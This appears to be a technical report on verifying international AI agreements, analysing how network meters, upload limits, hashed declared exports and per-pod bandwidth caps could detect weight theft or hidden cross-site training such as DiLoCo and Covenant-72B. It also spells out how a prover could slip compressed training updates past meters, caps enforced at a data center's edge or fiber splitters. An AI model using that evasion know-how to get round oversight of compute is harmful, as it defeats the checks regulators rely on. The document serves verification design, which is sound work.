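Greenblatt suggests a way to make stolen fragments of a model useless. A developer can reorder a model's neurons without affecting its answers. If the developer does this regularly, pieces that a thief copies at different times no longer fit together. This does not prevent the owner from exporting the model, because the owner knows the order and can reassemble the pieces, or can stop reordering the neurons during the export.

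Greenblatt also expects thieves to struggle to use more than a small part of the upload capacity, since customers would complain about strange or missing answers. But an owner can reserve capacity for itself, run its own customer accounts or accept a few complaints. The verifier is safer assuming that the prover can use all unchecked capacity.

When a company limits uploads to prevent theft, the delay gives its security team days to notice the theft and cut the connection. A verifier can't rely on that team, because it won't interrupt the owner's own export. The delay helps a verifier only if someone examines the records before the transfer is complete and has the right to stop it. Otherwise, the limit is useful only if it is so low that the model would be outdated on arrival.

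The second option is very restrictive. For the export of the four-bit Kimi K3 to take a year, the limit would have to be 3.8 GB a day, or about 0.36 Mb/s. At 3.2 bits per token, that allows 9.6 billion tokens a day, about 6 percent of the daily output of DeepSeek's service in February 2025. A research site that sends out only summaries could operate under such a limit, but the verifier would have to allow a commercial text service more capacity and check what its outputs contain.

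The limiting hardware would need the same protection as the gateway device. In the Security Level 5 draft, the organization installs and configures the limit itself, but a verifier would want to seal the hardware, measure the rate with its own equipment and approve any change. One simple approach is to use a connection that physically cannot exceed the limit, so that software cannot raise it. The prover could then exceed the limit only by replacing parts or using an undeclared link, and inspectors could look for either.

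An owner may also have good reasons to export a model. Anthropic says it offers Claude Opus 4.6 directly and through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds, which presumably requires copies of the weights in many buildings. Developers of open-weight models such as Kimi K3 publish the weights for anyone to download. A company defending itself can treat almost any large outbound transfer as suspicious, but an agreement that did so would forbid ordinary business.

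### What a declared export would need

An agreement could resolve this by letting the prover declare exports in advance and raising the upload limit for each one. The gateway device and the evaluation facility already provide most of the necessary checks. A declaration would need at least three items.

- **A hash of the exact file.** The prover would calculate it before the transfer, dividing the file into blocks in an agreed way. If the prover encrypts the file, the hash has to cover the encrypted version, because that is what crosses the link. The verifier could then compare the declaration with the gateway device's record without seeing the weights.
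- **The destination.** The declaration would name the receiving facility and the link. If that facility is also a declared one, a second device can record the arrival, and the two records should match.
- **A time window.** The limit would rise only between the agreed start and end, and only by the agreed amount. At 10 Gb/s, the four-bit Kimi K3 needs about 19 minutes, so the window can be short. If the transfer fails, the prover would ask for another window.

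The hash shows that the declared file left, but not what the file contains. Before approving the export, the verifier could ask the prover to open the file in the evaluation facility, supplying the key if the file is encrypted. The facility would load the model and run it on prompts from the site's earlier traffic. If the answers match the recorded ones, the file contains the model that the site has been serving. This check would not work for a model that has never served anyone. In that case, the parties could only check agreed properties, such as the number of parameters or the results of certain tests.

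A public release is easier to verify, because the verifier can hash its own copy, as with a public dataset. Developers often publish several versions at different precisions, and each would need its own hash.

Without hashes, a meter could check only the size and timing of a declared export. A transfer of 2.8 TB might be Kimi K3 at eight bits, or two different models with the same number of parameters at four bits. Size is more informative when the measured and declared sizes differ greatly. If a prover declares a 1.4 TB model for serving customers and the meter records 34 TB, the likely explanation is a full checkpoint, including optimizer state, which would let the other site continue the training. A transfer of 1.4 TB is weaker evidence that the other site won't continue the training, because it can still train the weights further with fresh optimizer state.

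A meter needs some tolerance because packet headers add around 3 percent to a typical transfer (about 42 GB for a 1.4 TB file) and the network may have to resend lost packets. That tolerance is too small for a second copy of Kimi K3 but large enough for a small model or a training dataset. The gateway device would avoid this problem because it hashes only the payloads.

### After a copy has left

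An upload limit slows the export of the first copy of a model's weights. Once that copy reaches another site, the recipient can duplicate it, run it or pass it on. The limit at the original site does not restrict any of this, and the meters there do not record it.

If every copy goes to a declared facility, the verifier can limit uploads there too, but the model is only as well protected as it is at the site with the loosest limit. Suppose one site allows 100 GB of unexplained output a day and another, which serves many more users, allows 10 TB. After a lawful transfer from the first to the second, the time needed to export the four-bit Kimi K3 falls from 14 days to less than three and a half hours. An agreement would therefore have to require a check of the receiving site's limit before a transfer is approved, and probably restrict the number of sites that may hold the model.

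None of these instruments can find a copy of the weights at an undeclared site. The hash is of little help, as with forbidden datasets, because even rounding the weights to fewer bits changes it. The prover can't show that it has deleted the copy either, because an empty drive at one location doesn't rule out copies on drives elsewhere.

Watermarks could help investigators trace an exported model if the copy later turns up. Brown and colleagues tested marks embedded in the weights and found them a cheap and reasonably robust way to trace stolen models. But the owner would normally insert the mark, and an owner who plans to export the model in secret has good reason to leave it out. The verifier could require a mark before approving a declared export. Investigators would still need access to the suspected copy's weights to read the mark, and a state that had hidden a data center would be unlikely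 to give them that access.

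## Synchronizing with other sites, from private fiber to Covenant-72B

A site can also obtain a model by helping to train it. When two data centers train a model together, each usually holds a complete copy, and they exchange data regularly to keep the copies the same. A verifier has reason to look for these exchanges because a prover could use them to combine several sites into a larger training run than it has declared, and because an undeclared site that takes part ends up with the finished model.

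### Gradient synchronization

The usual way to divide a training run between sites is data parallelism. Each training step has four parts:

1. Every site starts with the same weights and takes a different share of the next batch of text.
2. Its chips calculate a gradient, a list of numbers that indicates how to change each weight to predict that text better.
3. The sites exchange their gradients and average them.
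4. Every site changes its weights according to the average, so the copies are identical again.

A gradient has one number for every parameter, so each exchange is about as large as the model. A site that processes only a tenth of the text still sends a full gradient. If the sites skipped the exchange, their copies would drift apart into separate models, each trained on only part of the data.

Developers can also split the model itself, for example by giving each site some of its layers. The sites then exchange intermediate results, and the amount of data they send depends on how much text they process rather than the size of the model. Large runs mostly use these methods inside a data center, where the connections are fastest.

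### Conventional training over private fiber

Google trained its first Gemini model in several data centers. According to the technical notes *multicluster training*, each group of 4,096 chips held one copy of the model, and the groups synchronized both within and between sites. OpenAI later confirmed that it had used several clusters for GPT-4.5. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) notes that the distances between the sites are not public. Google's sites may have been close together, since SemiAnalysis reports that three of the company's sites around Council Bluffs, Iowa, are about 15 miles apart.

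Longer distances seem feasible too. Nvidia tested the training of a 340-billion-parameter model in two data centers 1,000 km apart, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* This 2025 analysis also contains a design for a much larger run, with 23 sites near existing American power plants and 4,800 km of fiber between them. Together, the sites would use 10 gigawatts and train a model with 72 trillion parameters in about 100 days. The sites would form a ring, with each one connected to two neighbors. At every step, each link would carry this much data in each direction:

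72 trillion parameters × 2 bytes = 144 TB

A training step would take about five seconds, and Epoch AI wanted the exchange between sites to add no more than a quarter of a second. That requires links of 6 petabits per second, about 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. But Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers.

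A meter would almost certainly detect this traffic. An average site in the design would have about 160,000 GPUs. Cankaya estimates that a text service of that size sends out about 480 Gb/s. The site's two links would together send out an average of 460 Tb/s, almost a thousand times as much. Newer chips generate more text than the ones in Cankaya's estimate, but not a thousand times more.

Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single large sites for as long as they can get enough power for them, but some are building fast networks between sites. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a dedicated optical network that connects its AI data centers in Wisconsin and Atlanta with older supercomputers. Microsoft added more than 120,000 miles of fiber in the United States in a year. It designed the combined system for many kinds of work, including pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning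 and generating synthetic data. TechInformed reports that the network supports OpenAI, Microsoft's own model developers and the Copilot assistant. A fast link between two sites is therefore only weak evidence that they are training a model together.

### DiLoCo and its successors

DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, makes the exchanges much less frequent. Google DeepMind researchers introduced it in 2023. Each site trains its own copy for a fixed number of steps, *H*, and then compares the result with the weights it had at the previous exchange:

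site's update = weights at the last exchange − weights now

The sites average these updates and apply the average to the weights from the last exchange. They also carry over part of the direction of earlier updates (momentum), which gives better models than plain averaging. The number of exchanges falls by a factor of *H*, but each exchange is still as large as the model, so the peak load on the link stays the same.

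Streaming DiLoCo lowers the peak bandwidth but not the total amount of data sent. It divides the model into fragments and synchronizes them at different times, while the chips continue training. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a one-billion-parameter model. With three fragments, the peak fell to a third, and the model was just as good.

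Both versions still require the sites to keep pace with each other. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. Each site sends fragments to a central synchronizer, which merges whatever has arrived and returns the result. If one site fails, the others continue. The experiments used 24 fragments and synchronized each one every 24 steps, so a site sent and received one fragment at every step. A meter would show a steady flow in both directions rather than bursts. The synchronizer runs on ordinary processors, so the building at the other end of the link may contain no AI chips.

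*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports a required bandwidth of 0.84 Gb/s in a simulation with eight data centers, compared with 198 Gb/s for conventional training. Google also trained a real 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over connections of 2 to 5 Gb/s. In tests with models of up to nine billion parameters, quality was about the same as with conventional training.

### Covenant-72B

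The largest published model trained in this way over the internet is Covenant-72B. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that anyone with suitable hardware could join. Each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs. A validator tested participants' updates on small samples of data and chose up to 20 for each exchange. A blockchain system paid the contributors. At least 70 participants contributed over the run, with an average of 16.9 in each exchange.

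Covenant-72B has 72.7 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Training took about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026). Participants trained for 20 minutes at a time, then exchanged updates for an average of 70 seconds, so their chips were computing 94.5 percent of the time.

Lidin and colleagues compared the result with K2 and Llama 2, two models of similar size trained in ordinary data centers, and with INTELLECT-1, an earlier and smaller model trained over the internet. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three tests: MMLU (academic knowledge), ARC-Challenge (school science) and HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation).

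| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 67.1 | 56.8 | 80.6 |
| K2 | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 65.5 | 53.8 | 82.9 |
| Llama 2 | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 65.6 | 57.4 | 84.3 |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 32.7 | 44.8 | 70.3 |

Covenant-72B performs about as well as the two data center models, despite being trained on less text. However, the models were trained on different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training over the internet. Covenant-72B scored only 62.5 on MMLU before a short final phase with better data, so its lead on that test comes from the data rather than the training method.

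The comparison models are also old. Rahman cites an estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4, about 44 times as many as for Covenant-72B. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?*, a separate analysis from Epoch AI, identifies a shortage of chips as the main obstacle to catching up. It considers training at the frontier over the internet technically feasible but decentralized developers unlikely to gather enough computing power this decade. A state with several large data centers would not have that shortage, so Covenant-72B is more worrying as a demonstration of the method than as a model.

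### Traffic at one participating site

Covenant-72B used a method called SparseLoCo, which exchanges updates as rarely as DiLoCo does but also compresses them:

1. The software divides the update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and selects the 64 largest changes in each.
2. It stores each selected change in two bits and adds 12 bits for the position in the block.
3. It saves what it left out and adds most of it to the next update, so small changes arrive late instead of disappearing.

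A block therefore takes 64 × 14 = 896 bits. Uncompressed, at 32 bits per number, it would take 131,072 bits, or 146 times as many. Against the 16-bit numbers common in training, the saving is half that, about 73-fold. For the whole model:

72.7 billion / 4,096 × 896 bits / 8 = 1.99 GB per update

Each participant uploaded its own update and downloaded everyone else's, up to 19 of them. An exchange took place every 21.2 minutes, which gives the following traffic at one site:

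| | Per exchange | Average rate | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent | 1.99 GB | 12.5 Mb/s | 135 GB |
| Received, with 20 participants | 37.8 GB | 238 Mb/s | 2.6 TB |

These amounts don't fit the 70-second communication time that Lidin and colleagues report for a connection limited to 110 Mb/s for uploads and 500 Mb/s for downloads. At those speeds, sending 1.99 GB takes about two and a half minutes, and receiving 37.8 GB takes about ten. Some of the transfer may have happened while the chips were computing, or the files may have been smaller than the settings imply. The totals are a better guide for a verifier than the 70 seconds, although they were calculated rather than measured.

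The run had about 6,190 exchanges, which would take 91 days at this pace. With the average number of participants, a site that took part throughout would have sent about 12 TB and received around 200 TB. A threshold of one petabyte of inbound data in 90 days would not catch this. The site's share of the training text would be even harder to notice, because each participant processed about 12 million tokens between exchanges. At four bytes per token, that is 47 MB, roughly a thousandth of what the participant received in updates.

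**Larger models.** With the same compression, an update for a trillion-parameter model is 27 GB. If two sites train for 30 ten-second steps between exchanges, each would send the other an average of 0.73 Gb/s. Conventional training with 1 TB updates needs 800 Gb/s, about 1,100 times as much. Nobody has published a test of SparseLoCo on a model that large, so the model quality at that scale is uncertain.

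**Longer intervals.** The sites can exchange updates less often, but this can make the model worse. Sarfi and colleagues tested this on a model with 512 million parameters and eight participants. With an exchange every 15 steps, the model was best when the sites sent about 3 percent of the numbers in each update. With an exchange every 100 steps, the best share was 25 percent, and the model was still worse than with the 15-step interval. The updates were eight times denser but the exchanges were less than seven times rarer, so the sites saved hardly any traffic.

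An upload limit can therefore hinder joint training more than it hinders a single export. Covenant-72B's 16-bit weights take up 145 GB, and each participant sent nearly that much data every day for three months. For a model the size of Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, one compressed update would be 77 GB. Under a limit of 100 GB a day, a site could send 1.3 updates a day, or one every 6,600 steps if a step takes ten seconds. The longest interval that Sarfi and colleagues tested was 250 steps. This protection depends on a low limit, because a commercial service that has to send out 100 TB a day could easily send these updates too.

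### What a meter would record

The table compares the traffic that a meter at one site would record for each of four systems. The INTELLECT-1 volume is an estimate based on one byte for each of the model's ten billion parameters.

| System | Volume | Outbound and inbound | Rhythm | Visible endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's design | 144 TB each way per link at every step | Equal | Every 5 seconds | Two neighboring data centers |
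| INTELLECT-1 | At least 10 GB each way per exchange | Roughly equal | Every 46 minutes | Other participants |
| Covenant-72B | 1.99 GB out and up to 37.8 GB in per exchange | 1 to 19 | Every 21 minutes | Cloudflare's storage service |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, in simulation | 0.84 Gb/s of bandwidth | Roughly equal | Nearly continuous | Central synchronizer |

A verifier who looked only for equal flows would miss Covenant-72B, because its participants left their updates in online storage and so never had to connect to each other. The meter would record the address of a company that stores files for a very large number of customers.

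A verifier who looked only for bursts would miss Decoupled DiLoCo, and bursts can be hard to use even when they occur. Kryś and colleagues note that INTELLECT-1 synchronized only once every 38 minutes and that developers can blur the pattern by varying the interval by several steps. The 38 minutes cover only computing, and the exchange took another 8.3 minutes on average, so the full cycle was about 46 minutes. Hourly traffic totals would not show that cycle.

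Whether synchronization stands out also depends on the site's lawful traffic.

A backup mostly moves data in one direction, and its size depends on how much has changed since the last one. The size of a synchronization update depends on the model and the compression settings, so it stays nearly the same for months. Thousands of transfers of almost exactly 1.99 GB would be unusual for backups. But two storage systems that copy each other's files at fixed times can produce a similar record, and Covenant's updates would be a tiny part of the traffic at a site that also sent 1 PB of backups a day.

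**Model distribution.** A company that sends a new model to its other data centers normally sends each version once and gets little back, which is easy to distinguish from months of regular two-way exchanges. Reinforcement learning is harder to distinguish from model distribution. One site can train the model and repeatedly send new weights to other sites, which use the model to attempt tasks and send back the answers as text. Kryś and colleagues consider this stage of training particularly suitable for distant sites. On a meter, its traffic could look like that of a company that updates its model often and logs its output.

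**Ordinary service.** Users send more prompts during the day than at night, while a training run continues around the clock. Training updates are easier to spot in inbound traffic, because a text service receives much less than it sends. Suppose a 200,000-GPU service takes part in a run like Covenant-72B, and the meter reports five-minute averages. If a full set of updates arrives within one reading, it adds 1 Gb/s to a normal inbound flow of 11 Gb/s, which is easy to see. The site's own update adds only 53 Mb/s to an outbound flow of 600 Gb/s.

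Averaging over many exchanges would not reveal the outbound update. If normal outbound traffic varies by 1 percent, or 6 Gb/s, averaging 6,190 exchanges reduces the random variation to about 76 Mb/s, which is still more than the update. Averaging would clearly reveal the inbound flow, even with only two sites in the run, when that flow would also be just 53 Mb/s per reading. A 1 percent variation in inbound traffic is only 110 Mb/s, and the same averaging reduces it to 1.4 Mb/s. Averaging works only if the exchanges happen at regular intervals. For a steady flow like Decoupled DiLoCo's, the verifier has only the running total, which is no more accurate than the estimate of normal traffic.

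A meter can therefore rule out conventional training of a large model across sites, and it can often detect low-communication training at a site with little other traffic. At a busy commercial site, it can't reliably detect low-communication training or rule it out. The gateway device would help, because a compressed update, like a smuggled checkpoint, would fail a challenge if it were presented as a chat answer or a backup.

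### Combining the records of several sites

Kryś and colleagues discuss a related problem, in which a developer avoids a legal limit on training by dividing the work among several cloud companies, so that each company sees only a small job. They think records of data volumes and network addresses might reveal the connection, but that this will be difficult unless the companies share their records. If three groups of chips at different companies exchange similar amounts of data at the same times for six weeks, they are probably working on the same model, but none of the companies could establish this from its own records.

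An agreement would partly solve this problem by giving the verifier the meter records from every declared facility. The verifier could search them for sites whose traffic rises and falls together, even if each site appears to communicate only with a storage company. It would still need the storage company's records to confirm that the sites read each other's files.

Rahman, who works at MIRI, is more pessimistic and expects that a determined developer could defeat internet traffic monitoring. He recommends tracking chips, encouraging whistleblowers and gathering intelligence instead. But his analysis concerns small, unregistered groups of chips on ordinary internet connections. A verifier at a declared facility has an easier task, because it knows where the chips are and which declared cables to measure.

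### Matching both ends of a link

If a declared link connects two declared sites, the verifier can put a meter at each end and compare the records:

1. The verifier sets the clocks of both meters. A signal takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 km through fiber, so data that leaves one site should reach the other almost immediately.
2. It compares the number of bytes sent and received in each interval. A small difference may come from lost packets. A persistent shortage suggests that some of the data goes somewhere else, and a surplus suggests that another source is using the same fiber.
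3. It compares the traffic with both sites' declarations. If one site declares backups, the other should have storage that grows by about the same amount.
4. It looks for evidence of training at both sites, such as power use that drops at every exchange.

With a gateway device at each end, the verifier can also compare hashes of the traffic. For the hashes to match, both devices have to group packets the same way and hash the data in the same form. Data hashed before encryption at one site, for example, will not match data hashed after encryption at the other.

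Byte counts can match even if someone else received the data, because a splitter installed along the route could copy the signal without removing any bytes. A splitter that diverts 5 to 10 percent of the light would weaken the signal by 0.2 to 0.5 decibels. The verifier could look for a sudden loss of that size, but a repair or a bent cable might cause the same loss.

If the other end is at an undeclared site, the verifier has only one of the two records, so it can't cross-check the prover's description of the traffic. It knows how much data passed, when, and to which address. It can't check whether that address belongs to the final recipient, and it can't visit the building to see whether it contains storage, AI chips or only equipment that forwards the data.

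An agreement could avoid many of these cases by requiring bulk traffic from a declared facility to go only to other declared facilities or to storage sites with their own meters. Users would still connect from everywhere, so some traffic would always have an unverified end. For that traffic, the verifier could set a volume limit and challenge some of the hashes. The comparison would miss any undeclared link between two declared sites.

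## A cap of one megabit per second and what it does at facility scale

At a busy commercial site, ordinary traffic can hide low-communication training, so a verifier can't count on a meter to detect it. A bandwidth cap, an enforced upper limit on how fast a link can carry data, would slow the training even if no one detected it. The cap has to be high enough for the chips to answer users but too low for them to exchange training updates. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives an example cap of 1 Mb/s for a single pod of 128 GPUs. If an agreement added up the caps of all the pods and enforced the total at the edge of a large data center, low-communication training with other sites could continue almost unhindered.

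### The calculation for one pod

The example uses Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta with 405 billion parameters. For most of the training, Meta arranged its H100 GPUs in groups of 128, with one copy of the model in each group. Scher and Thiergart use the same group size for their pods, since they expect 128 GPUs to be enough to serve a model efficiently. GPUs in the same pod keep their fast connections to each other, and the cap applies to traffic between the pod and everything else.

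1. In ordinary training, a pod exchanges a full set of gradients at every step. At 16 bits per value, that is about 812 GB in each direction. A step took 6.2 seconds, so the link has to carry 131 GB/s.
2. To serve users, a pod has to receive their prompts. Meta measured about 5,000 input tokens per second on 16 GPUs, which would be 40,000 on 128. At 17 bits per token, the pod needs 85 kilobytes per second (KB/s). Answers need only about 17 KB/s, because a model writes more slowly than it reads.
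3. Low-communication methods such as DiLoCo reduce the training traffic. Scher and Thiergart assume that each exchange is 100 times smaller and happens 100 times less often. That gives 8.12 GB every 620 seconds, or 13.1 MB/s.
4. The cap has to lie between 85 KB/s and 13.1 MB/s. They suggest 125 KB/s, which is 1 Mb/s, in each direction.

Under this cap, an exchange that the prover wants to make every ten minutes would take 18 hours. Training would become about a hundred times slower, so a run planned for three months would take around 26 years.

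Training needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as inference, but low-communication methods reduce that factor to about 150, which leaves a much narrower range between the two for the cap. Scher and Thiergart call their adjustment for these methods rough and a large source of error. They based it on DiLoCo experiments with small models and on a fine-tuning method that compressed gradients 117-fold. Since then, a full training run, Covenant-72B, has achieved about 73-fold compression relative to 16-bit numbers, so the compression assumption seems reasonable.

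A prover could also split the model itself among the pods, which would then exchange intermediate results for every token in addition to any gradients. Scher and Thiergart consider 128 pods that supposedly serve users but actually train one very deep model this way. If each intermediate result consists of 5,000 numbers of 16 bits, the cap allows:

1,000,000 bits/s / (5,000 × 16 bits) = 12.5 tokens per second

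Compressing the results 100-fold would raise this to 1,250 tokens per second. Meta trained Llama about 2,000 times faster.

The cap restricts users more than the calculation suggests. By Cankaya's estimate, 128 GPUs generate about 192,500 tokens per second, 24 times as many as in the Llama example. Sending only the token IDs takes 3.3 Mb/s, while sending the tokens in OpenAI's streaming format takes 385 Mb/s. The operator would therefore have to apply the streaming format outside the pod, and the verifier would probably have to raise the cap to around 4 Mb/s. At that rate, low-communication training would still be about 26 times slower than without a cap.

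### Fast-transfer windows

A pod can't serve users until it has loaded a model, and loading Llama 3.1 405B at 1 Mb/s would take about 75 days. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose a physical switch with two positions, one for the cap and one for normal speed. The pod could use the fast setting occasionally, for example once every 48 hours. At 400 Gb/s, the model would load in about 16 seconds. Inspectors and cameras could monitor the switch's position without access to the model or the users' data.

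They leave the details of these windows to later work, but these matter because loading this model once transfers 38 times as much data as the cap allows in two days. If pods could also exchange training updates during a window, they could synchronize every 48 hours without compressing anything. At Llama's pace, the synchronizations would be about 28,000 steps apart, compared with 500 in the original DiLoCo experiment, so the resulting model would probably be much worse. Even so, the verifier would have no reason to permit the exchange.

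A window for loading models needs to carry only inbound data, so the verifier could open it in that direction alone and admit only files whose hashes match an approved model. This would prevent the prover from using the window to send out a checkpoint or distribute new training updates. Operators who change models often would need more windows, but each could be very short.

### A prototype on four GPUs

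In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (July 2026) tested how well traffic distinguishes training from inference. They used two servers, each with two A100 GPUs, joined by a 100 Gb/s link. A small program on each server recorded the traffic and sent its readings to a database every 15 seconds.

| Workload | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training of two small language models | 2 to 3 GB/s |
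| DiLoCo training with an exchange every 500 steps | Bursts of 0.15 to 0.20 GB/s, with almost nothing in between |
| Generating images | Peaks of about 700 KB/s |
| Generating text | About 10 KB/s on average |

The largest model Sarbakysh and Moskvin trained was Llama 3.1 8B. DiLoCo reduced the traffic for training it from over 10 TB to about 100 GB, but the system still flagged the run. It had two alert thresholds, a rate of 1 MB/s and a total of 2 GB in an hour, and the DiLoCo bursts were at least 150 times the rate threshold. They also propose 1 MB/s as a hard limit, which is 8 Mb/s, or eight times the 1 Mb/s cap in the Llama calculation.

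The DiLoCo run did not compress its updates as strongly as Covenant-72B did. With Covenant-72B's compression, an update for an eight-billion-parameter model would be about 0.22 GB, and nine would fit under the hourly threshold. The test therefore shows that simple thresholds can catch uncompressed DiLoCo, but not that they would catch every low-communication method on a model this small. The threshold is much more restrictive for large models, since a compressed update for a trillion-parameter model is 27 GB and would use up more than 13 hours of the allowance.

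The inference results also come from light loads. The text service received one request every two seconds and wrote answers of about 500 words. Image generation at the same request rate already came close to the 1 MB/s threshold. Even if all four GPUs shared that work, a pod of 128 GPUs producing images at the same rate per GPU would send about 22 MB/s. That is more than the 13.1 MB/s in the Llama calculation for low-communication training, so a cap high enough to allow this image generation would also allow the training. Scher and Thiergart suggest restricting many pods to text and adding oversight for pods that handle images or video.

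Newer chips narrow the gap between training and inference traffic for text as well. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that 72 current GPUs serving DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, could process up to about 10,000 tokens per second each. At two bytes per token, the GPUs together would need 1.4 MB/s, more than eleven times the 1 Mb/s cap. Ordinary training of the same model with ten-second steps would need about 134 GB/s in each direction. That is about 95,000 times the inference traffic, down from 1.5 million times for Llama. The gap is still wide enough for a cap that allows inference and blocks ordinary training, but it leaves much less room for a cap that must also stop low-communication training.

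The monitoring program runs on the prover's own machines, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin describe it as trivial to spoof, so it would not be usable against a state that wants to cheat. It also covers only the main network card and the connections inside each server, so it would miss traffic on a separate management network. It takes a reading only every 15 seconds, so the rate alert can miss a short burst, although the hourly total would still catch a large one. A hard limit in sealed equipment that carries all of the pod's traffic does not have these last two problems. Sarbakysh and Moskvin mention a concurrent prototype by Amodo that is closer to such a limit, in which a separate processor on the network card limits the traffic of each server tray.

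### A looser cap with random routing

Lucid Computing's 2026 design, *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, allows each pod 1 Gb/s in each direction, averaged over 60 seconds. That is a thousand times the cap in the Llama example, although the pod has only 72 GPUs. The company based its cap on the most data that a fully loaded rack of Nvidia's GB200 chips could need. Text prompts would take 5 to 6 MB/s, and prompts with many images up to 60 MB/s. The cap, equivalent to 125 MB/s, is about twice that upper figure.

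The cap can be this loose because the design aims only to prevent the training of models much larger than the ones the pods serve. In the main example, each pod can serve a model with six trillion parameters, and the prover secretly wants to train one with 60 trillion. The weights and other data needed for training would take at least 480 TB. The fastest memory in one rack holds 13.5 TB, so a single copy would need about 36 racks. DiLoCo reduces traffic between complete copies of a model, but here the parts of each copy would have to communicate with each other over capped links at every training step.

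A second restriction makes that communication harder. All requests to the pods pass through routers that choose a pod at random. An intermediate result is useful only to a pod that holds the next part of the model, so most results would arrive at the wrong place and use up that pod's bandwidth. Lucid Computing estimates the effect with this formula:

slowdown = T × 2(S − 1) × b / (f × cap)

Here T is the number of tokens per second that each pod could process in unrestricted training, S is the number of parts into which the prover divides the model, b is the size of an intermediate result in bytes, and f is the share of pods that can use it. Each token has to cross every boundary between parts twice, once forward and once backward. If the prover also uses the rack's slower memory, 16 parts are enough and one pod in 16 can use a given result. With T at 12,000 and the results compressed fourfold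 to 8,000 bytes:

12,000 × 30 × 8,000 × 16 / 125,000,000 ≈ 370

The prover would need about 370 times as many GPU-hours as without the restrictions. Lucid Computing calls 350 a conservative minimum, but the estimate is less certain than that. The company generated the analysis behind it with Claude, and the analysis seems to assume that the rack has a peak speed of 720 petaflops (720 × 10^15 operations per second) in 8-bit arithmetic. Rahman lists the same rack at 162 petaflops in 16-bit arithmetic. Halving the precision typically doubles the speed, which would give 324 petaflops in 8-bit arithmetic and a slowdown of about 170 times. The slowdown could also fall to around 25 times if the prover could choose which pods each router serves, so the design requires random reassignment under the auditor's control.

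The design protects much less well against smaller models. A trillion-parameter model fits into one rack even during training, so each pod could hold a complete copy. With Covenant-72B's compression and an exchange every 30 ten-second steps, two copies would each send an average of 0.73 Gb/s, which is below the cap. Random routing would not help much, because every pod could use the same averaged update. Lucid Computing makes no claims about models that fit into a single pod and proposes checking for them later by rerunning samples of the work.

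Random routing would also increase the computation needed to serve legitimate users, because consecutive requests from one conversation would go to different pods, which would have to process the earlier text again. In vLLM's coding sessions, nearly all of the input was repeated text, so the extra work could be considerable. The pods could also do nothing except answer requests. A machine outside the pod would run any programs or web searches the model called for and return the results as a new request. Nobody has built or attacked the design yet, but the company plans to test a first version on a partner's cluster.

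### The same cap at the edge of the building

A verifier might prefer to enforce the cap at the data center's external links, where there are far fewer cables to inspect. None of the three proposals calculates the effect, so the figures here are a new extrapolation from Scher and Thiergart's example rather than published results. A site with 200,000 GPUs contains about 1,560 pods of 128. If each pod may use 1 Mb/s, the site as a whole may use:

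200,000 / 128 × 1 Mb/s = 1.56 Gb/s

The table shows how long one set of updates for Llama 3.1 405B would take to leave sites of different sizes if the combined cap applied only at the boundary.

| GPUs at the site | Combined cap | Full gradients (812 GB) | Compressed 100-fold (8.12 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 1 Mb/s | 75 days | 18 hours |
| 12,800 | 100 Mb/s | 18 hours | 11 minutes |
| 200,000 | 1.56 Gb/s | 69 minutes | 42 seconds |

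The largest site can get around the limit by acting as one participant in the training run. Its pods combine their updates over the fast network inside the building, and the site sends only the result to its partner. That result is the size of one update however many GPUs produced it, while the combined cap grows with every pod the operator adds.

If each pod has its own cap, combining the updates inside the building doesn't help, because every pod with a copy of the model must first send its own update through a 1 Mb/s connection. That takes 18 hours even after compression, and adding pods does not shorten it. Per-pod caps also restrict training among the pods within the site, which a cap at the site boundary does not.

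At 42 seconds per exchange, the boundary cap would have almost no effect on low-communication training. The sites in the Llama example exchange updates every 620 seconds and can keep training during the transfer. A site this large would probably train a larger model, but the cap's effect would grow only gradually with model size. With Covenant-72B's compression, sending an update for a model the size of Kimi K3 would take six and a half minutes. For the 72-trillion-parameter model in Epoch AI's design, it would take 2.8 hours, or around 2,000 five-second training steps. Developers have not shown that low-communication training works well with intervals that long, so the cap might be an obstacle at that size.

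The boundary cap of 1.56 Gb/s would be more effective against ordinary training across sites. If two sites had to exchange full Llama gradients after every 6.2-second step, each exchange would take 69 minutes, and training would be hundreds of times slower. But the cap is too low for a text service at full capacity. Cankaya's figures imply that 200,000 GPUs would send about 5 Gb/s even in the most compact format and 600 Gb/s in OpenAI's streaming format. With a cap of 600 Gb/s, the same gradient exchange would take 11 seconds, less than twice as long as one training step. That cap would do little to prevent cross-site training, although a meter would easily register the extra traffic.

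At a large enough site, any boundary cap that lets in enough text for all the pods also lets in enough data for low-communication training, so choosing a different cap does not solve the problem. Prompts need 85 KB/s per pod, while joint training in the Llama example needs 13.1 MB/s for the whole site. The two are equal at 154 pods, or about 20,000 GPUs. If text takes 1.4 MB/s per 72 GPUs, as Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate for newer chips, the threshold drops below 700 GPUs, though this figure is rough because newer chips would also train faster and might exchange updates more often.

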